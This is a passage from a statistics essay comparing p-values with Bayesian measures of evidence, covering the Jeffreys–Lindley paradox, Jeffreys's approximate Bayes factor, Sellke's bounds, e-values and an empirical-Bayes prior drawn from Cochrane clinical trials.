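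They also offer a version in terms of frequencies for readers who distrust priors. In it, a hypothetical astronomer looks through old records of tests where the truth eventually became known, and finds that half of the null hypotheses were true. She picks out the tests with a z-value between 1.96 and 2, in either direction. A true null hypothesis produces such a result with probability 0.0044, and a false one with probability at most 0.016. So the null hypothesis was true in at least 0.0044/(0.0044 + 0.016), or about 22%, of the tests she picked. The familiar 5% error rate instead measures how often true null hypotheses produce a z-value of 1.96 or more in either direction.

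Berger and Sellke trace most of the gap between the p-value and the posterior probability to the words "at least as extreme". Suppose a Bayesian has the lump at 1/2 and the uniform prior, and learns only that one sex outnumbered the other by 711 or more. This has a probability of about 0.023 if the chances are equal, and 0.993 under the alternative, because almost every value of θ would produce a far larger difference. Her posterior probability for equal chances is therefore about 0.023, the same as the p-value. When she then learns that the difference was exactly 711, her probability rises to 0.95, because equal chances explain such a small difference much better than almost any other value of θ does.

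So the two-sided p-value approximates a posterior probability of the null hypothesis, but for someone who has a very vague alternative and knows only part of the result. The analyst knows the exact count, and so has no good reason to use that posterior.

### Does one value deserve half the prior?

Casella and Berger attribute the disagreement between the posterior and the p-value to the lump of prior probability at zero. In a one-sided test of "zero or less", with half the prior on each side of zero and a positive estimate, the null hypothesis's half favours the null most when it is all at zero, as close as possible to the estimate. They therefore argue that a lump at zero biases the prior towards the null hypothesis as much as possible, so the disagreement isn't surprising. For z = 1.645, the one-sided p-value is 0.05, but with half the prior at zero and the rest anywhere above it, the posterior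 probability of zero is at least 0.21.

The prior on the births is strong. It gives θ a probability of 0.5 of being exactly 1/2 and 0.01 of lying elsewhere between 0.49 and 0.51. Someone who held this prior and then learned that the true proportion was within one percentage point of half would have to be 98% sure that it was exactly half. Vardeman doubted that any scientist asked to sketch her beliefs about a physical constant would draw a spike at the current best value. He argued that good scientists treat their theories as convenient fictions and ask whether another theory predicts enough better to be worth switching to.

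Berger and Sellke agree that exact null hypotheses are rarely realistic, with extrasensory perception as a possible exception. They defend the lump of prior probability on the null value as an approximation to a narrow interval around it, which is accurate when the likelihood is nearly constant across the interval. The approximation is close for the city's births. If the null hypothesis is that θ lies between 0.4995 and 0.5005, and half the prior is spread evenly over that range, its posterior probability is 0.954, compared with 0.950 for the exact value. Berger and Sellke also prove that, if the estimate is at least one standard error outside the interval, the lower bound for symmetric priors is exactly the same as for a point null.

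*50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) notes that an interval also lets the analyst use a single prior for both hypotheses, which avoids the paradox. A uniform prior gives the range from 0.4995 to 0.5005 a probability of 0.001, and the birth data raise this to about 0.02. The odds increase by a factor of 21, as they do when the interval starts with a prior probability of one half, so the data support near-equality to the same degree in both analyses. The posterior probability is low only because the prior probability is low. Replacing the point with an interval doesn't settle whether the region around 1/2 deserves special weight.

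In some problems, much of the prior probability clearly belongs near one value. Berger and Sellke give the example of an experimenter who hopes to show that vitamin C helps against colds. Many people believe that it does nothing, but few believe that it does harm. The prior probability of "no benefit" should therefore be concentrated near an effect of zero, not spread over harmful effects as in the symmetric priors that Casella and Berger used.

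Another commentator, Morris, gave an example where a lump would be silly. A candidate in a close election polls 20, 200 or 2,000 voters and wants to know whether she is ahead. Past results suggest a normal prior for her share of the vote, centred on 1/2 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Berger and Sellke kept his numbers but applied them to a comparison of two new treatments that may well both be useless, and put half the prior probability on exactly 1/2.

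| Result | One-sided p-value | Election: probability of 1/2 or less | Treatments: probability of exactly 1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 of 20 | 0.021 | 0.204 | 0.436 |
| 115 of 200 | 0.020 | 0.047 | 0.302 |
| 1,046 of 2,000 | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.387 |

In the election, the posterior probability approaches the p-value as the poll grows, but in the comparison of treatments it never comes close. The data cannot show which analysis is right, because that depends on whether there is a reason to single out a share of exactly 1/2.

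Records from many populations put the proportion of boys at around 51%, so a demographer would have no reason to assign half her prior probability to a proportion of exactly 1/2. The example illustrates the mathematics well, but its posterior probability of 0.95 isn't a sensible degree of belief about a real city. Casella and Berger would go further and replace most tests with a confidence interval, which here runs from 0.5005 to 0.5067.

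### Bayesian quantities that do equal the two-sided p-value

Several statisticians have instead looked for another posterior quantity that matches the two-sided p-value. Shi and Yin's "two-sided posterior probability" doubles the smaller directional probability. For the births under a uniform prior, this doubles 0.012 to give 0.023 after rounding. Using it at the 5% level means declaring a difference whenever one direction has a posterior probability of at least 97.5%. Yin and Shi present this as reconciling Lindley's paradox. It removes the conflict, but only by replacing the question of whether the chances are equal with the question of which sex is likelier.

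In the 1970s, Arthur Dempster proposed a quantity with a more direct meaning: the likelihood of the null value divided by the likelihood of θ. Since θ has a posterior distribution, so does this ratio. For a normal mean with a flat prior, Dempster found that the posterior probability that the ratio exceeds 1 is exactly the two-sided p-value (Smith and Ferrari, 2014, *Generalizations related to hypothesis testing with the Posterior distribution*). The p-value is then the posterior probability that the true value fits the data worse than the null value does.

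The proof uses a normal estimate x and a null value of zero. A value θ fits worse than zero if it is further from x than zero is, which means that θ is below 0 or above 2x. The posterior is a normal curve centred on x, so each of these tails has probability Φ(−|z|). For the births, the values that fit worse than 1/2 are those below 0.5 and those above 0.5072, each with probability 0.012. Pratt thought nobody would naturally ask whether θ lies outside this interval, but the likelihood ratio at least gives a reason to ask.

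The posterior probability is 0.91 that the true proportion fits the data at least three times as well as 1/2, but only 0.53 that it fits at least ten times as well. A p-value of 0.023 is therefore compatible with evidence that most people would call modest.

Murray Aitkin extended the result in 1997. It holds exactly for a normal mean with an unknown standard deviation, and approximately in large samples for most smooth models. Smith and Ferrari prove exact equality for a wider family, including scale parameters with the prior 1/θ. For scale parameters, the matching p-value ranks possible results by their density on a logarithmic scale, so the equality can depend on the choice of test statistic as well as the prior.

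Their article also mentions that if the prior under the alternative is proper, the posterior average of the likelihood ratio is the Bayes factor. This explains much of the conflict. For the births, the ratio exceeds 1 with a probability of only 0.023, yet its average is 19. Values of θ outside the range from 0.5 to 0.5072 have almost no posterior probability, but 1/2 fits so much better than most of them that they contribute over 99% of the average. The p-value depends on how often the null value fits better than the true one, but not on how much better. The Bayes factor depends on both, so it is heavily influenced by values that the data have practically ruled out.

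Michael Evans reports two numbers from the same posterior. Under the uniform prior, the density at 1/2 rises from 1 to 19, so the births support 1/2 in the sense that they make it more credible. But there is a 97.7% posterior probability that the true proportion is a value whose density rose even more. The two numbers are consistent, and neither requires a lump of prior probability at 1/2.

Some Bayesians reject comparing likelihoods across a posterior altogether. In *Inherent Difficulties of Non-Bayesian Likelihood-based Inference*, Gelman, Robert and Rousseau (2010) argue that Aitkin's use of this comparison is incompatible with a Bayesian perspective. They describe such methods as attempts to reach Bayesian conclusions without accepting what Bayesian inference requires.

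Neither Dempster's quantity nor Shi and Yin's measures belief in the null hypothesis. Suppose a village has five boys and five girls. Both quantities equal 1, since neither direction is favoured and no value fits better than 1/2. But nobody should be certain of equal chances after ten births, and with the lump and the uniform prior the posterior probability is a more sensible 0.73. When the chances really are equal, more births don't bring either quantity closer to 1. Among such cities with 98,451 births, both quantities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as two-sided p-values are, and the same would be true with a million births. With the lump, the posterior probability of equal chances is typically about 0.995 in these cities, and it falls below 1/2 in fewer than one in a thousand of them.

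## 704 published t-tests: what a p-value lacks as evidence about an exact null

For the births, anyone who knew the p-value, the number of births and the prior could work out the posterior probability of equal chances. Most papers report a p-value and a sample size, so readers who choose a prior should be able to do the same for published tests. In *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values*, Frederik Aust, Samuel Pawel and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers checked how well this works by comparing the p-value from each of 704 t-tests in published psychology papers with a default Bayes factor for the same data.

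A default Bayes factor uses priors set by convention. Here the null hypothesis is that the effect is exactly zero. Under the alternative, the effect, measured in standard deviations, has a Cauchy prior with half its probability between −1 and 1. Under both hypotheses, the unknown standard deviation σ has the improper prior 1/σ, whose arbitrary constant cancels in the Bayes factor.

Smaller p-values went with stronger evidence against the null hypothesis, and on logarithmic scales the p-values and Bayes factors lay roughly along a straight line. But the p-values made the evidence look much stronger than the Bayes factors did, and the scatter around the line depended on sample size. When Aust and colleagues combined each p-value with the effective sample size, the result was within a factor of three of the Bayes factor except in very small samples. They took that margin from Jeffreys, who thought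 an error of this size would seldom affect what a researcher did next.

They also examined 39 comparisons of two proportions from medical papers that reported null results. The p-value alone had no clear relationship to the Bayes factor there, but the p-value combined with the sample size again matched it closely. One likely reason is that null results all have fairly large p-values, so most of the variation in the evidence comes from the sample size.

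The approximation and the Bayes factor used the same Cauchy prior, so these comparisons test the arithmetic but don't show that the prior is a good one for psychology.

### Jeffreys's approximate Bayes factor

Jeffreys worked out the approximation in the 1930s. Let x be a normally distributed estimate with standard error s, let z = x/s, and let g be the prior density of the effect θ under the alternative. If the effect is zero, the density of the estimate is

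exp(−z²/2) / (s√(2π))

Under the alternative, it is an average over the prior:

∫ exp(−(x − θ)²/2s²) / (s√(2π)) × g(θ) dθ

The first part of this integral, as a function of θ, is a bell curve centred on x with an area of 1. If s is small, the curve is so narrow that g hardly changes across it, and the integral is close to g(x), the height of the prior at the estimate. Dividing the first density by the second gives the Bayes factor for the null hypothesis:

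BF ≈ exp(−z²/2) / (s√(2π) × g(x))

The two-sided p-value determines z², so it supplies the exponential. The sample size comes in through s, which equals σ/√n if σ is the standard deviation of one observation:

BF ≈ A√n × exp(−z²/2), where A = 1/(σ√(2π) × g(x))

Jeffreys described A as "usually not far from 1". It is exactly 1 for a normal prior centred on the estimate with standard deviation σ. This is one form of the unit-information prior, which carries as much information as one observation because a single measurement also has a standard error of σ. *A general approximation to nested Bayes factors with informed priors* (2022) shows that evaluating the integral exactly for this prior replaces √n with √(n + 1), a difference of about 5% with ten observations.

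Centring the prior on the estimate uses the data twice, once to choose the alternative and again to test it, which favours the alternative in small samples. It is more defensible to centre the prior on the null value. The approximation then becomes

BF ≈ √n × exp(−½z² × (n − 1)/n)

In these formulas n is the effective sample size. For a paired t-test like Student's, it is the number of pairs. For two independent groups of n₁ and n₂ people, it is n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂), so two groups of 100 count as 50 observations. Groups of 20 and 1,000 count as slightly fewer than 20, because n is always less than the size of the smaller group, however large the other group is.

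Wagenmakers also found a shortcut that readers can apply in their heads. Bayesian Spectacles' *From p-values to Bayes Factors with 3p√n* gives the Bayes factor for the null hypothesis as about 3p√n for p-values up to 0.10, √(pn) for p-values from 0.10 to 0.50, and p^(1/4)√n for larger ones. The first rule works because the height of a normal curve and the area of its tails shrink at nearly the same rate. The height relative to the peak, exp(−z²/2), is 2.9 times the p-value at p = 0.05, 3.6 times at 0.01 and 4.5 times at 0.001, so the shortcut exaggerates the evidence against the null hypothesis when p is very small.

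| P-value | Effective sample size | Approximation, prior centred on the null | Shortcut 3p√n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 100 | 1.5 to 1 for the null | 1.5 to 1 for the null |
| 0.005 | 100 | 4.9 to 1 against | 6.7 to 1 against |
| 0.01 | 50 | 3.7 to 1 against | 4.7 to 1 against |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 3.6 to 1 for the null | 3 to 1 for the null |

With 100 observations, p = 0.05 is weak evidence *for* an effect of zero, while p = 0.005 is moderate evidence against it. As in the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, p = 0.01 is evidence against an effect of zero with 50 observations but evidence for it with 10,000. The change happens at about 750 observations.

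The strength of evidence behind a large p-value also depends on the sample size. A p-value of 0.3 favours the null hypothesis by only 2 to 1 with 10 observations but by about 6 to 1 with 100. With an effective sample size of n, the evidence for the null can reach at most √n to 1, when the estimate is exactly zero. Researchers who want evidence of 10 to 1 that a treatment does nothing therefore need an effective sample size of at least 100, which takes 200 people in each of two groups.

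### When the approximation fails

Aust and colleagues list several conditions, most of which come from replacing the integral with g(x):

- The estimate must be roughly normal, which is often false in small samples. In Student's sleep trial, the two-sided p-value of 0.0028 and ten patients give about 17 to 1 against equal drugs. The exact t-test calculation with the same prior gives 25 to 1.
- The standard error must be small compared with the width of the prior. Otherwise the approximation leans towards the alternative if the estimate is near the peak of the prior, and towards the null hypothesis if it is far out in the tail. With the unit-information prior, five observations are enough to keep this error to about 10% for effects up to 1.5 standard deviations.
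- The prior must be smooth and proper, with some density at the estimate. If the prior allows only beneficial effects and the estimate is harmful, g(x) is zero and the formula has no answer.
- Any other parameters that the two hypotheses share must have vague priors, or be orthogonal to the effect (roughly, learning about them must reveal nothing about the effect).
- The p-value must not include a correction for multiple comparisons, because a reader could not then recover z from it.

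### A weak prior still needs a width

The unit-information prior is weak. In a psychology experiment, it gives about 95% probability to effects between −2 and 2 standard deviations, which covers nearly everything a psychologist is likely to find. With 100 observations, its standard deviation is ten standard errors, so conclusions about the effect's direction are nearly the same as under a flat prior.

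To test an exact value, as in the fertiliser example, someone still has to choose the prior's width, because Jeffreys's formula divides by the prior's height at the estimate. For p = 0.05 and 100 observations, the data favour the null hypothesis by 1.5 to 1 under the unit-information prior. They would favour the alternative by 2.1 to 1 under a normal prior one-fifth as wide, and the null by about 15 to 1 under one ten times as wide.

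Two default priors that both sound reasonable can give very different Bayes factors. Aust and colleagues used two default tests for the 39 comparisons of proportions. One puts a separate flat prior between 0 and 1 on each group's rate, and the other puts a standard normal prior on the logarithm of the odds ratio. If about 5% of patients in each group have a heart attack, the second prior is about eight times as high as the first near a difference of zero, so its Bayes factor for the null hypothesis is about one-eighth as large. The approximation comes close to both Bayes factors, but it gives no reason to choose one over the other.

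Even the sample size can be counted in more than one way. *Generalized Jeffreys's approximate objective Bayes factor* (Velidi, Kalaria and colleagues, 2025) extends the approximation to tests of several parameters at once and applies it to 71,126 results from the registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Velidi and colleagues count everyone in a two-group comparison, so two groups of 100 have n = 200, where Aust and colleagues would use 50. Because the Bayes factor depends on √n, this doubles the odds in favour of the null. In a trial of the migraine drug lasmiditan, the lowest dose had a p-value of 0.009 for relief of the most bothersome symptom, and Velidi and colleagues get a Bayes factor of 1.06 to 1 for no effect. If the groups were equal in size, Aust and colleagues' convention would give nearly 2 to 1 for an effect.

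By their count, 35.5% of the results with p ≤ 0.05 provide no more than 3 to 1 evidence for an effect, and 487 favour no effect by more than 3 to 1. They list 4,088 significant results whose Bayes factor favours no effect as candidate type I errors, meaning rejections of a true null hypothesis. They argue that the share of such results among all findings is close to the significance level over a wide range of levels, as expected of type I errors.

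That can't be right for most of them. About 40,300 of the findings were not significant at the 5% level. If the p-values are valid and nobody chose which ones to report, about 95% of the true null hypotheses should be among these. So there are at most about 42,500 true null hypotheses, which would produce about 2,100 type I errors. On those assumptions, roughly half of the 4,088 or more are real effects, probably small ones. A Bayes factor slightly in favour of no effect is weak evidence, so it is not surprising that it is often misleading.

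### Bounds that need no sample size

Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, avoided choosing a width by looking for the strongest evidence that a p-value could represent. In Sellke (2017), in *On the Interpretation of P-Values*, the derivation treats the p-value itself as the data. If the null hypothesis is true, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so their density is 1. If it is false, small p-values are more common, which Sellke describes with the density

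f(p) = ξp^(ξ−1), where ξ is between 0 and 1

The smaller ξ is, the more the p-values pile up near zero. Since the density under the null hypothesis is 1, f(p) is also the Bayes factor against it. For p below 1/e, or about 0.37, f(p) is largest when ξ = 1/ln(1/p), where it equals

1/(−e × p × ln p)

This is 2.46 at p = 0.05 and 13.9 at p = 0.005. The next table compares it with the Bayes factors given by the unit-information prior and by the normal prior, centred on the null value, whose width most favours the alternative. All the figures are Bayes factors against the null hypothesis, so values below 1 favour the null.

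| P-value | Unit-information prior, n = 100 | Most favourable normal prior | Sellke, Bayarri and Berger's bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.005 | 4.9 | 11 | 14 |
| 0.001 | 21 | 41 | 53 |

Wagenmakers suggests that people who distrust the unit-information prior report the range between the first two Bayes factors. For p = 0.05 and 100 observations, the ends of that range are 1.5 to 1 for the null hypothesis and 2.1 to 1 against it, so the result is close to neutral under any of these priors.

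The bounds are low because, as in Berger and Sellke's astronomer example, results just under 0.05 are never much more common when the null hypothesis is false than when it is true. Sellke and colleagues show that a large effect makes them rarer, because most p-values are then far smaller. If the true effect is four standard errors from zero, only 0.5% of studies produce a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05, compared with 1% if the null hypothesis is true.

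The formula isn't a strict limit for every test. In a t-test with three degrees of freedom and p = 0.001, Sellke finds that an ordinary normal prior can give a Bayes factor more than 2.5 times the bound. The bound never favours the null hypothesis, whatever the data, and Sellke and colleagues accept that this makes it biased against the null. They recommend a proper Bayes factor when there is a definite alternative, and the bound for checking whether a model fits with no alternative in mind.

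Sellke also estimates that if real effects in a field typically produce p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, the Bayes factor against the null hypothesis is about three-quarters of the bound, or 1.8 at p = 0.05 and 6 at p = 0.01. The estimate doesn't depend on sample size, so in large studies it contradicts the Bayes factor from the unit-information prior.

Which of them is right depends on why some studies are larger than others. Researchers who expect a small effect often plan a large study to detect it. In that case, the prior should get narrower as the sample grows, and a given p-value means about the same in large and small studies. The unit-information prior treats study size as unrelated to effect size, which seems more reasonable for an analysis of 100,000 existing hospital records than for a trial planned around a particular effect. Bradley Efron and Alan Gous, whom Sellke quotes, thought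 medical scientists would find it "shocking" to be told that p = 0.01 in a large sample is barely worth mentioning.

### Conflict with one hypothesis

A defender of p-values can reply that a p-value measures how badly the data conflict with one hypothesis, whatever the alternatives are, and was never meant to compare two. Sander Greenland and others express this conflict as a surprise value, −log₂ p, in bits. A result of n bits is as surprising as n heads in a row from a fair coin. A p-value of 0.05 is 4.3 bits, only a little more surprising than four heads in a row, and 0.005 is 7.6 bits.

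Aust and colleagues use a coin to show that the same p-value can come with strong support for one alternative over the null and almost none for another. Five heads in five tosses have a one-sided p-value of 1/32, or exactly 5 bits of surprise if the coin is fair. The result is 32 times as probable with a two-headed coin as with a fair one, but only 1.17 times as probable if the person tossing gets heads about 51.5% of the time.

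Now suppose the fifth toss lands tails. The p-value is 0.19, still a mild conflict with fairness. But a two-headed coin can't produce a tail, so the same data prove that the coin is not two-headed. The p-value can't reflect this because its calculation uses only the probabilities for a fair coin.

So the reply is fair, but it means a researcher can't tell from a p-value alone how far to change her mind. Bayesian Spectacles discusses an experiment on flag priming, the idea that seeing a flag influences people's attitudes, with t = 2.02 on 181 degrees of freedom and p = 0.045. With a flat prior, the odds are about 43 to 1 that the effect is positive rather than negative. If the experiment had two equal groups, the effective sample size was about 46, and Jeffreys's approximation gives almost exactly even odds between some effect and none. As with the board game, the data are much stronger evidence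 about the effect's direction than about whether it exists.

### What a measure of evidence should do

Chugg and colleagues find that p-values and Bayes factors have nearly opposite strengths. A p-value can count against a hypothesis without an alternative, and it limits how often researchers reject a true one. But its meaning depends on the sample size, and it doesn't increasingly favor a true null hypothesis as data accumulate. A Bayes factor with a prior fixed in advance does better on both, but it always needs an alternative and in general doesn't limit the rate of false rejections. Chugg and colleagues caution against ranking the two by counting these properties, since different schools care about different ones.

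They argue that e-values combine many of these strengths. An e-value is a number calculated from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the money a gambler has after staking $1 against the null hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true. An e-value of 20 means she has turned her $1 into $20, and if the null hypothesis is true, her chance of doing at least this well is no more than 5%. She can stake her winnings on the next study, so researchers can multiply the e-values from a series of independent studies. The product remains valid even if they ran the second study only because the first looked promising, whereas an ordinary combined p-value would not.

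The default Bayes factor against the null hypothesis in the 704 t-tests is also an e-value, so it has an error guarantee that many Bayes factors lack. Jeffreys's approximation has the same guarantee for a normal estimate and a fixed sample size if the unit-information prior is centred on the null value, because the Bayes factor against a true null hypothesis then averages exactly 1. If the prior is centred on the estimate, that average is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. The shortcut 3p√n comes from this second version and also lacks the guarantee.

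An analyst can also convert a p-value directly into an e-value, for example with the formula κp^(κ−1), where κ is between 0 and 1. Sellke used the same density for his bound, but the analyst has to fix κ before seeing the data. With κ = ½, a p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of 2.2, and 0.005 becomes 7.1. Sellke's values for the same p-values, 2.46 and 13.9, come from picking the best κ after seeing the data, so they are not valid e-values. To reach an e-value of 20 with κ = ½, the analyst needs a p-value of about 0.0006.

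A small e-value doesn't necessarily support the null hypothesis. Someone who never risks her dollar always ends up with $1, whether or not there is an effect. The result also depends on how she bets, which the Cauchy prior determines in the default t-test. If she spreads her money over effects of several standard deviations and the true effect is a tenth of one, she will lose money at first and need a large sample to win it back.

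## 23,551 clinical trials: how often the flat-prior probability is right

With a flat prior and a normal estimate, the posterior probability that an estimate has the right direction is 1 − p/2, where p is the two-sided p-value. For z = 1.96, this is 0.975. Because the posterior and the p-value come from the same calculation, their agreement is not evidence that 97.5% of such estimates have the right direction. We can check that, at least roughly, against the results of past trials.

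van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2024), in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, took the main result of each of 23,551 randomised trials in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a large collection of evidence on medical treatments. They estimated how often a result with a given p-value falls on the same side of zero as the true effect. For p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, the answer was about 95%, which is lower than any figure the flat prior gives in that range.

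### Estimating effects that nobody has observed

Nobody knows the true effects in these trials, so van Zwet and colleagues inferred the distribution of those effects from the z-values. A z-value is the true effect divided by the standard error, plus a random error with a standard normal distribution. If no treatment had any effect, the z-values would follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The observed distribution is much wider, and the extra width comes from the true effects.

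They described the z-values as a mixture of four normal curves, all centred on zero. The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so subtracting 1 from the variance of each curve removes the random error. For the second curve, 1.74² − 1 is about 2.03, so the standard deviation falls from 1.74 to about 1.42.

| Share of trials | Standard deviation of the z-values | Standard deviation of the true effects, in standard errors |
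| --- | --- | --- |
| 32% | 1.17 | 0.61 |
| 31% | 1.74 | 1.42 |
| 30% | 2.38 | 2.16 |
| 7% | 5.73 | 5.64 |

The last column describes a prior for a new trial, estimated from old ones, an approach called empirical Bayes. The method comes from *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020). They used nearly the same trials, tried up to six curves, and found that using more than four made no discernible difference.

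In the fitted distribution, half of the true effects are smaller than 0.84 standard errors. Researchers who want a 90% chance of a significant result plan for an effect of about 3.2 standard errors, so most treatments fall well short of what their investigators hoped for. The typical trial had only a 13% chance of reaching significance, given its true effect. The 2020 paper stresses that this doesn't mean the trials were planned badly, since investigators choose a sample size that would detect a worthwhile benefit, and many treatments don't provide one.

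The method assumes that each estimate is unbiased and roughly normal, with a known standard error. According to the 2020 paper, this is reasonable for trials with at least 60 patients. The method also assumes that the true effects follow a mixture of normal curves centred on zero. Such a mixture is symmetric and peaks at zero, so small effects are more common than large ones, and positive and negative effects are equally likely. Van Zwet and colleagues ignored the sign of each z-value because the database doesn't show whether a given outcome is good or bad for the patient.

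### How often the direction is right

For p-values between 0.05 and 0.10, the flat prior gives a 95% to 97.5% probability that the direction of the observed effect is right, but van Zwet and colleagues estimate that it is right in 91% of trials. For p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, the flat prior gives 97.5% to 99.5%, and their estimate is 95%.

We can also use the four curves to find the probability that a trial with one exact z-value has the right direction. If the true effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of τ standard errors, this probability is Φ(z·τ/√(τ² + 1)), as in the sleep drug trial. At z = 1.96, it is 0.85, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97 for the four curves. We weight each value by the probability that the trial belongs to that curve. A z-value of 1.96 is less likely under the narrowest curve than under the next two, so the narrowest curve's weight falls from 32% to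 26%, while theirs rise to 36% and 34%. The widest curve has the remaining 4%. The weighted average is 0.93.

An estimate with z = 1.96 therefore has about a 7% chance of pointing the wrong way, nearly three times the 2.5% from the flat prior. The same calculation at other z-values gives:

| z-value | Two-sided p-value | Right direction, flat prior | Right direction, Cochrane prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
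| 1 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 1.7 | 0.09 | 0.955 | 0.89 |
| 1.96 | 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.93 |
| 2.58 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.976 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.999 | 0.991 |

Across all the trials, the flat prior gives an average probability of 83% that the estimated effect has the right direction, but the direction is right in 79% of them. To be 97.5% sure of the direction, a reader needs a p-value of about 0.01, not the 0.05 that the flat prior implies.

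The flat prior also gives every 95% confidence interval a 95% probability of containing the true effect. In the Cochrane trials, van Zwet and colleagues estimate that this probability is 97% when p is above 0.05 and 89% when p is below 0.05. The average over all trials is still 95%, as the frequentist guarantee requires. But a reader who looks at an interval because the result was significant should be less than 95% confident that it contains the true effect.

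### EOLIA as an ordinary trial

The EOLIA trial of ECMO for severe lung failure had a z-value of about 1.7. Under a flat prior, the probability that early ECMO reduces deaths is about 0.955. Under the Cochrane prior it is about 0.89, so the probability that it doesn't rises from one in 22 to about one in nine.

The estimated size of the benefit changes more. If the four curves apply to EOLIA's own standard error, the best estimate of the relative risk rises from 0.76 to about 0.85. The next table compares the Cochrane prior with the flat prior and with the strongly sceptical prior that Goligher and colleagues used in their reanalysis.

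| Benefit from early ECMO | Flat prior | Cochrane prior | Strongly sceptical prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| any reduction in deaths | 95% | 89% | 88% |
| at least 2 percentage points | 92% | 80% | 78% |
| relative risk below 0.67 | 22% | 6% | 0% |

For the first two questions, the prior that Goligher and colleagues put at the limit of what is reasonable gives almost the same answers as treating EOLIA like any other trial in the Cochrane Database. By that standard, it is a fairly ordinary prior, unlike the "minimally informative" one.

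Some doctors still take the flat-prior figure at face value. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites EOLIA's 96% and the 98% from ANDROMEDA-SHOCK, a septic shock trial, as cases where non-significance "masked decisive evidence". With the Cochrane prior, those figures fall to about 89% and 92%. These are good reasons to think the treatments help, but odds of 8 to 1 and 11 to 1 are hardly decisive. The guide also warns against taking "positive" results from underpowered trials at face value, because such trials exaggerate effects. The same warning applies to a flat-prior posterior, because it is centered on the trial's own estimate.

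### The same information with a different meaning

The correction uses no further data from the trial. Under the Cochrane prior, the probability that the estimate has the right direction rises steadily with the size of the z-value, starting from 0.5 at zero, so we can work out the corrected probability from the p-value or the reverse. The data therefore supply the same information under either prior, but how confident that information should make us changes, because it depends on how large true effects tend to be.

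In the blog post *Understanding p-values*, the statistician Andrew Gelman describes this as a choice of what to average over. The usual interpretation of a p-value averages over the results a trial could have had if the treatment did nothing. The Cochrane study, which he co-wrote, averages over trials with many different true effects. He considers both interpretations valid, since they apply to different questions about the same number.

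Unlike the Bayes factors for the 704 t-tests, the conversion doesn't require the sample size, because the Cochrane prior is measured in standard errors and so gets narrower as trials get larger. The 2020 paper assumes that a trial's true effect, measured in standard errors, is unrelated to the standard error itself. If larger trials tended to have larger effects on this scale, a reader who also knew the standard error could improve on the table.

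### What is wrong with the flat prior

Gelman had objected to flat priors before the Cochrane study. He once read one-sided p-values as posterior probabilities, but came to think that this usually overstated the certainty. Under a flat prior, an estimate one standard error above zero gives an 84% probability that the true effect is positive, or odds of about 5 to 1. Gelman found this absurd, because chance alone would be expected to produce estimates of that size.

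Chance can't be the whole explanation. If true effects were usually many standard errors in size, few estimates would land one standard error above zero, and those that did would still have the right direction about 84% of the time. The 84% figure is too high only if true effects tend to be small. In the Cochrane trials they do, which lowers the figure to 76%.

Gelman's main example is a study reporting that attractive parents have more daughters. After adjustment for multiple comparisons, the two-sided p-value was about 0.2, so a flat prior gives a 90% probability that the effect is in the reported direction. But the study reported a difference of eight percentage points in the proportion of girls, while factors such as the mother's age and the season of birth change it by less than half a point. Gelman suggests that a prior based on this knowledge would lower the probability to around 60%.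 The added information weakens the conclusion here, although people often expect an "informative" prior to strengthen it.

Frank Harrell, a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University, objects that a flat prior favours impossibly large effects. Suppose individual measurements have a standard deviation of 1, so that a difference of 3 between two groups would be enormous. If the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation above 4.45, it gives a probability of more than one half to a difference larger than 3 in either direction. As the prior gets flatter, this probability approaches 1. Harrell concludes that anyone who uses a flat prior, or a frequentist method that agrees with one, is in effect assuming that effects larger than anyone has ever seen are likely.

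This is a good reason to doubt that anyone believes the prior, but ruling out the impossible effects would not fix the posterior. In EOLIA, a prior that is flat for relative risks between 0.44 and 2.25, and zero elsewhere, still gives a 95.5% probability of benefit. The overconfidence comes from the plausible range, where the flat prior makes a relative risk of 0.6 as credible as one of 0.95. In the Cochrane trials, small effects are much more common than large ones, so an estimate some way from zero is more likely to be partly due to luck.

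### Greenland and Poole's defence

Greenland and Poole accept that flat priors are usually absurd in context, but still think the flat-prior reading is useful. People will keep reading p-values as probabilities of hypotheses, so Greenland and Poole would rather teach them the directional reading than leave them with the false one. They also suggest treating the flat-prior probability as a summary of the data before anyone adds outside knowledge.

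Greenland and Poole's most useful suggestion is to treat p/2 as a lower bound on the probability that the estimated direction is wrong, as with the sleep drugs. The bound holds under the Cochrane prior because that prior is symmetric about zero with a single peak. At z = 1.96, the probability is 0.07 and the bound is 0.025. Greenland and Poole say that p/2 will be close to the probability if the prior's standard deviation is more than about twice the standard error. Only the two widest Cochrane curves meet this condition, and they account for 37% of the trials, so p/2 isn't a good approximation for most trials.

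Reported this way, EOLIA's probability of benefit would be *at most* about 95.5% for someone who started out neutral and thought small effects more likely than large ones. This would have been harder to mistake for decisive evidence than "96%". A doctor who already had good reason to expect a benefit could still arrive at a higher probability, as happened with the prior based on earlier ECMO studies.

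Gelman also prefers bounds based on real prior information to taking a flat-prior probability literally. He and Greenland later worked on the Cochrane study, which proposes using its results as a check on naive readings or as a starting point for a treatment-specific prior.

### Do p-values exaggerate the evidence?

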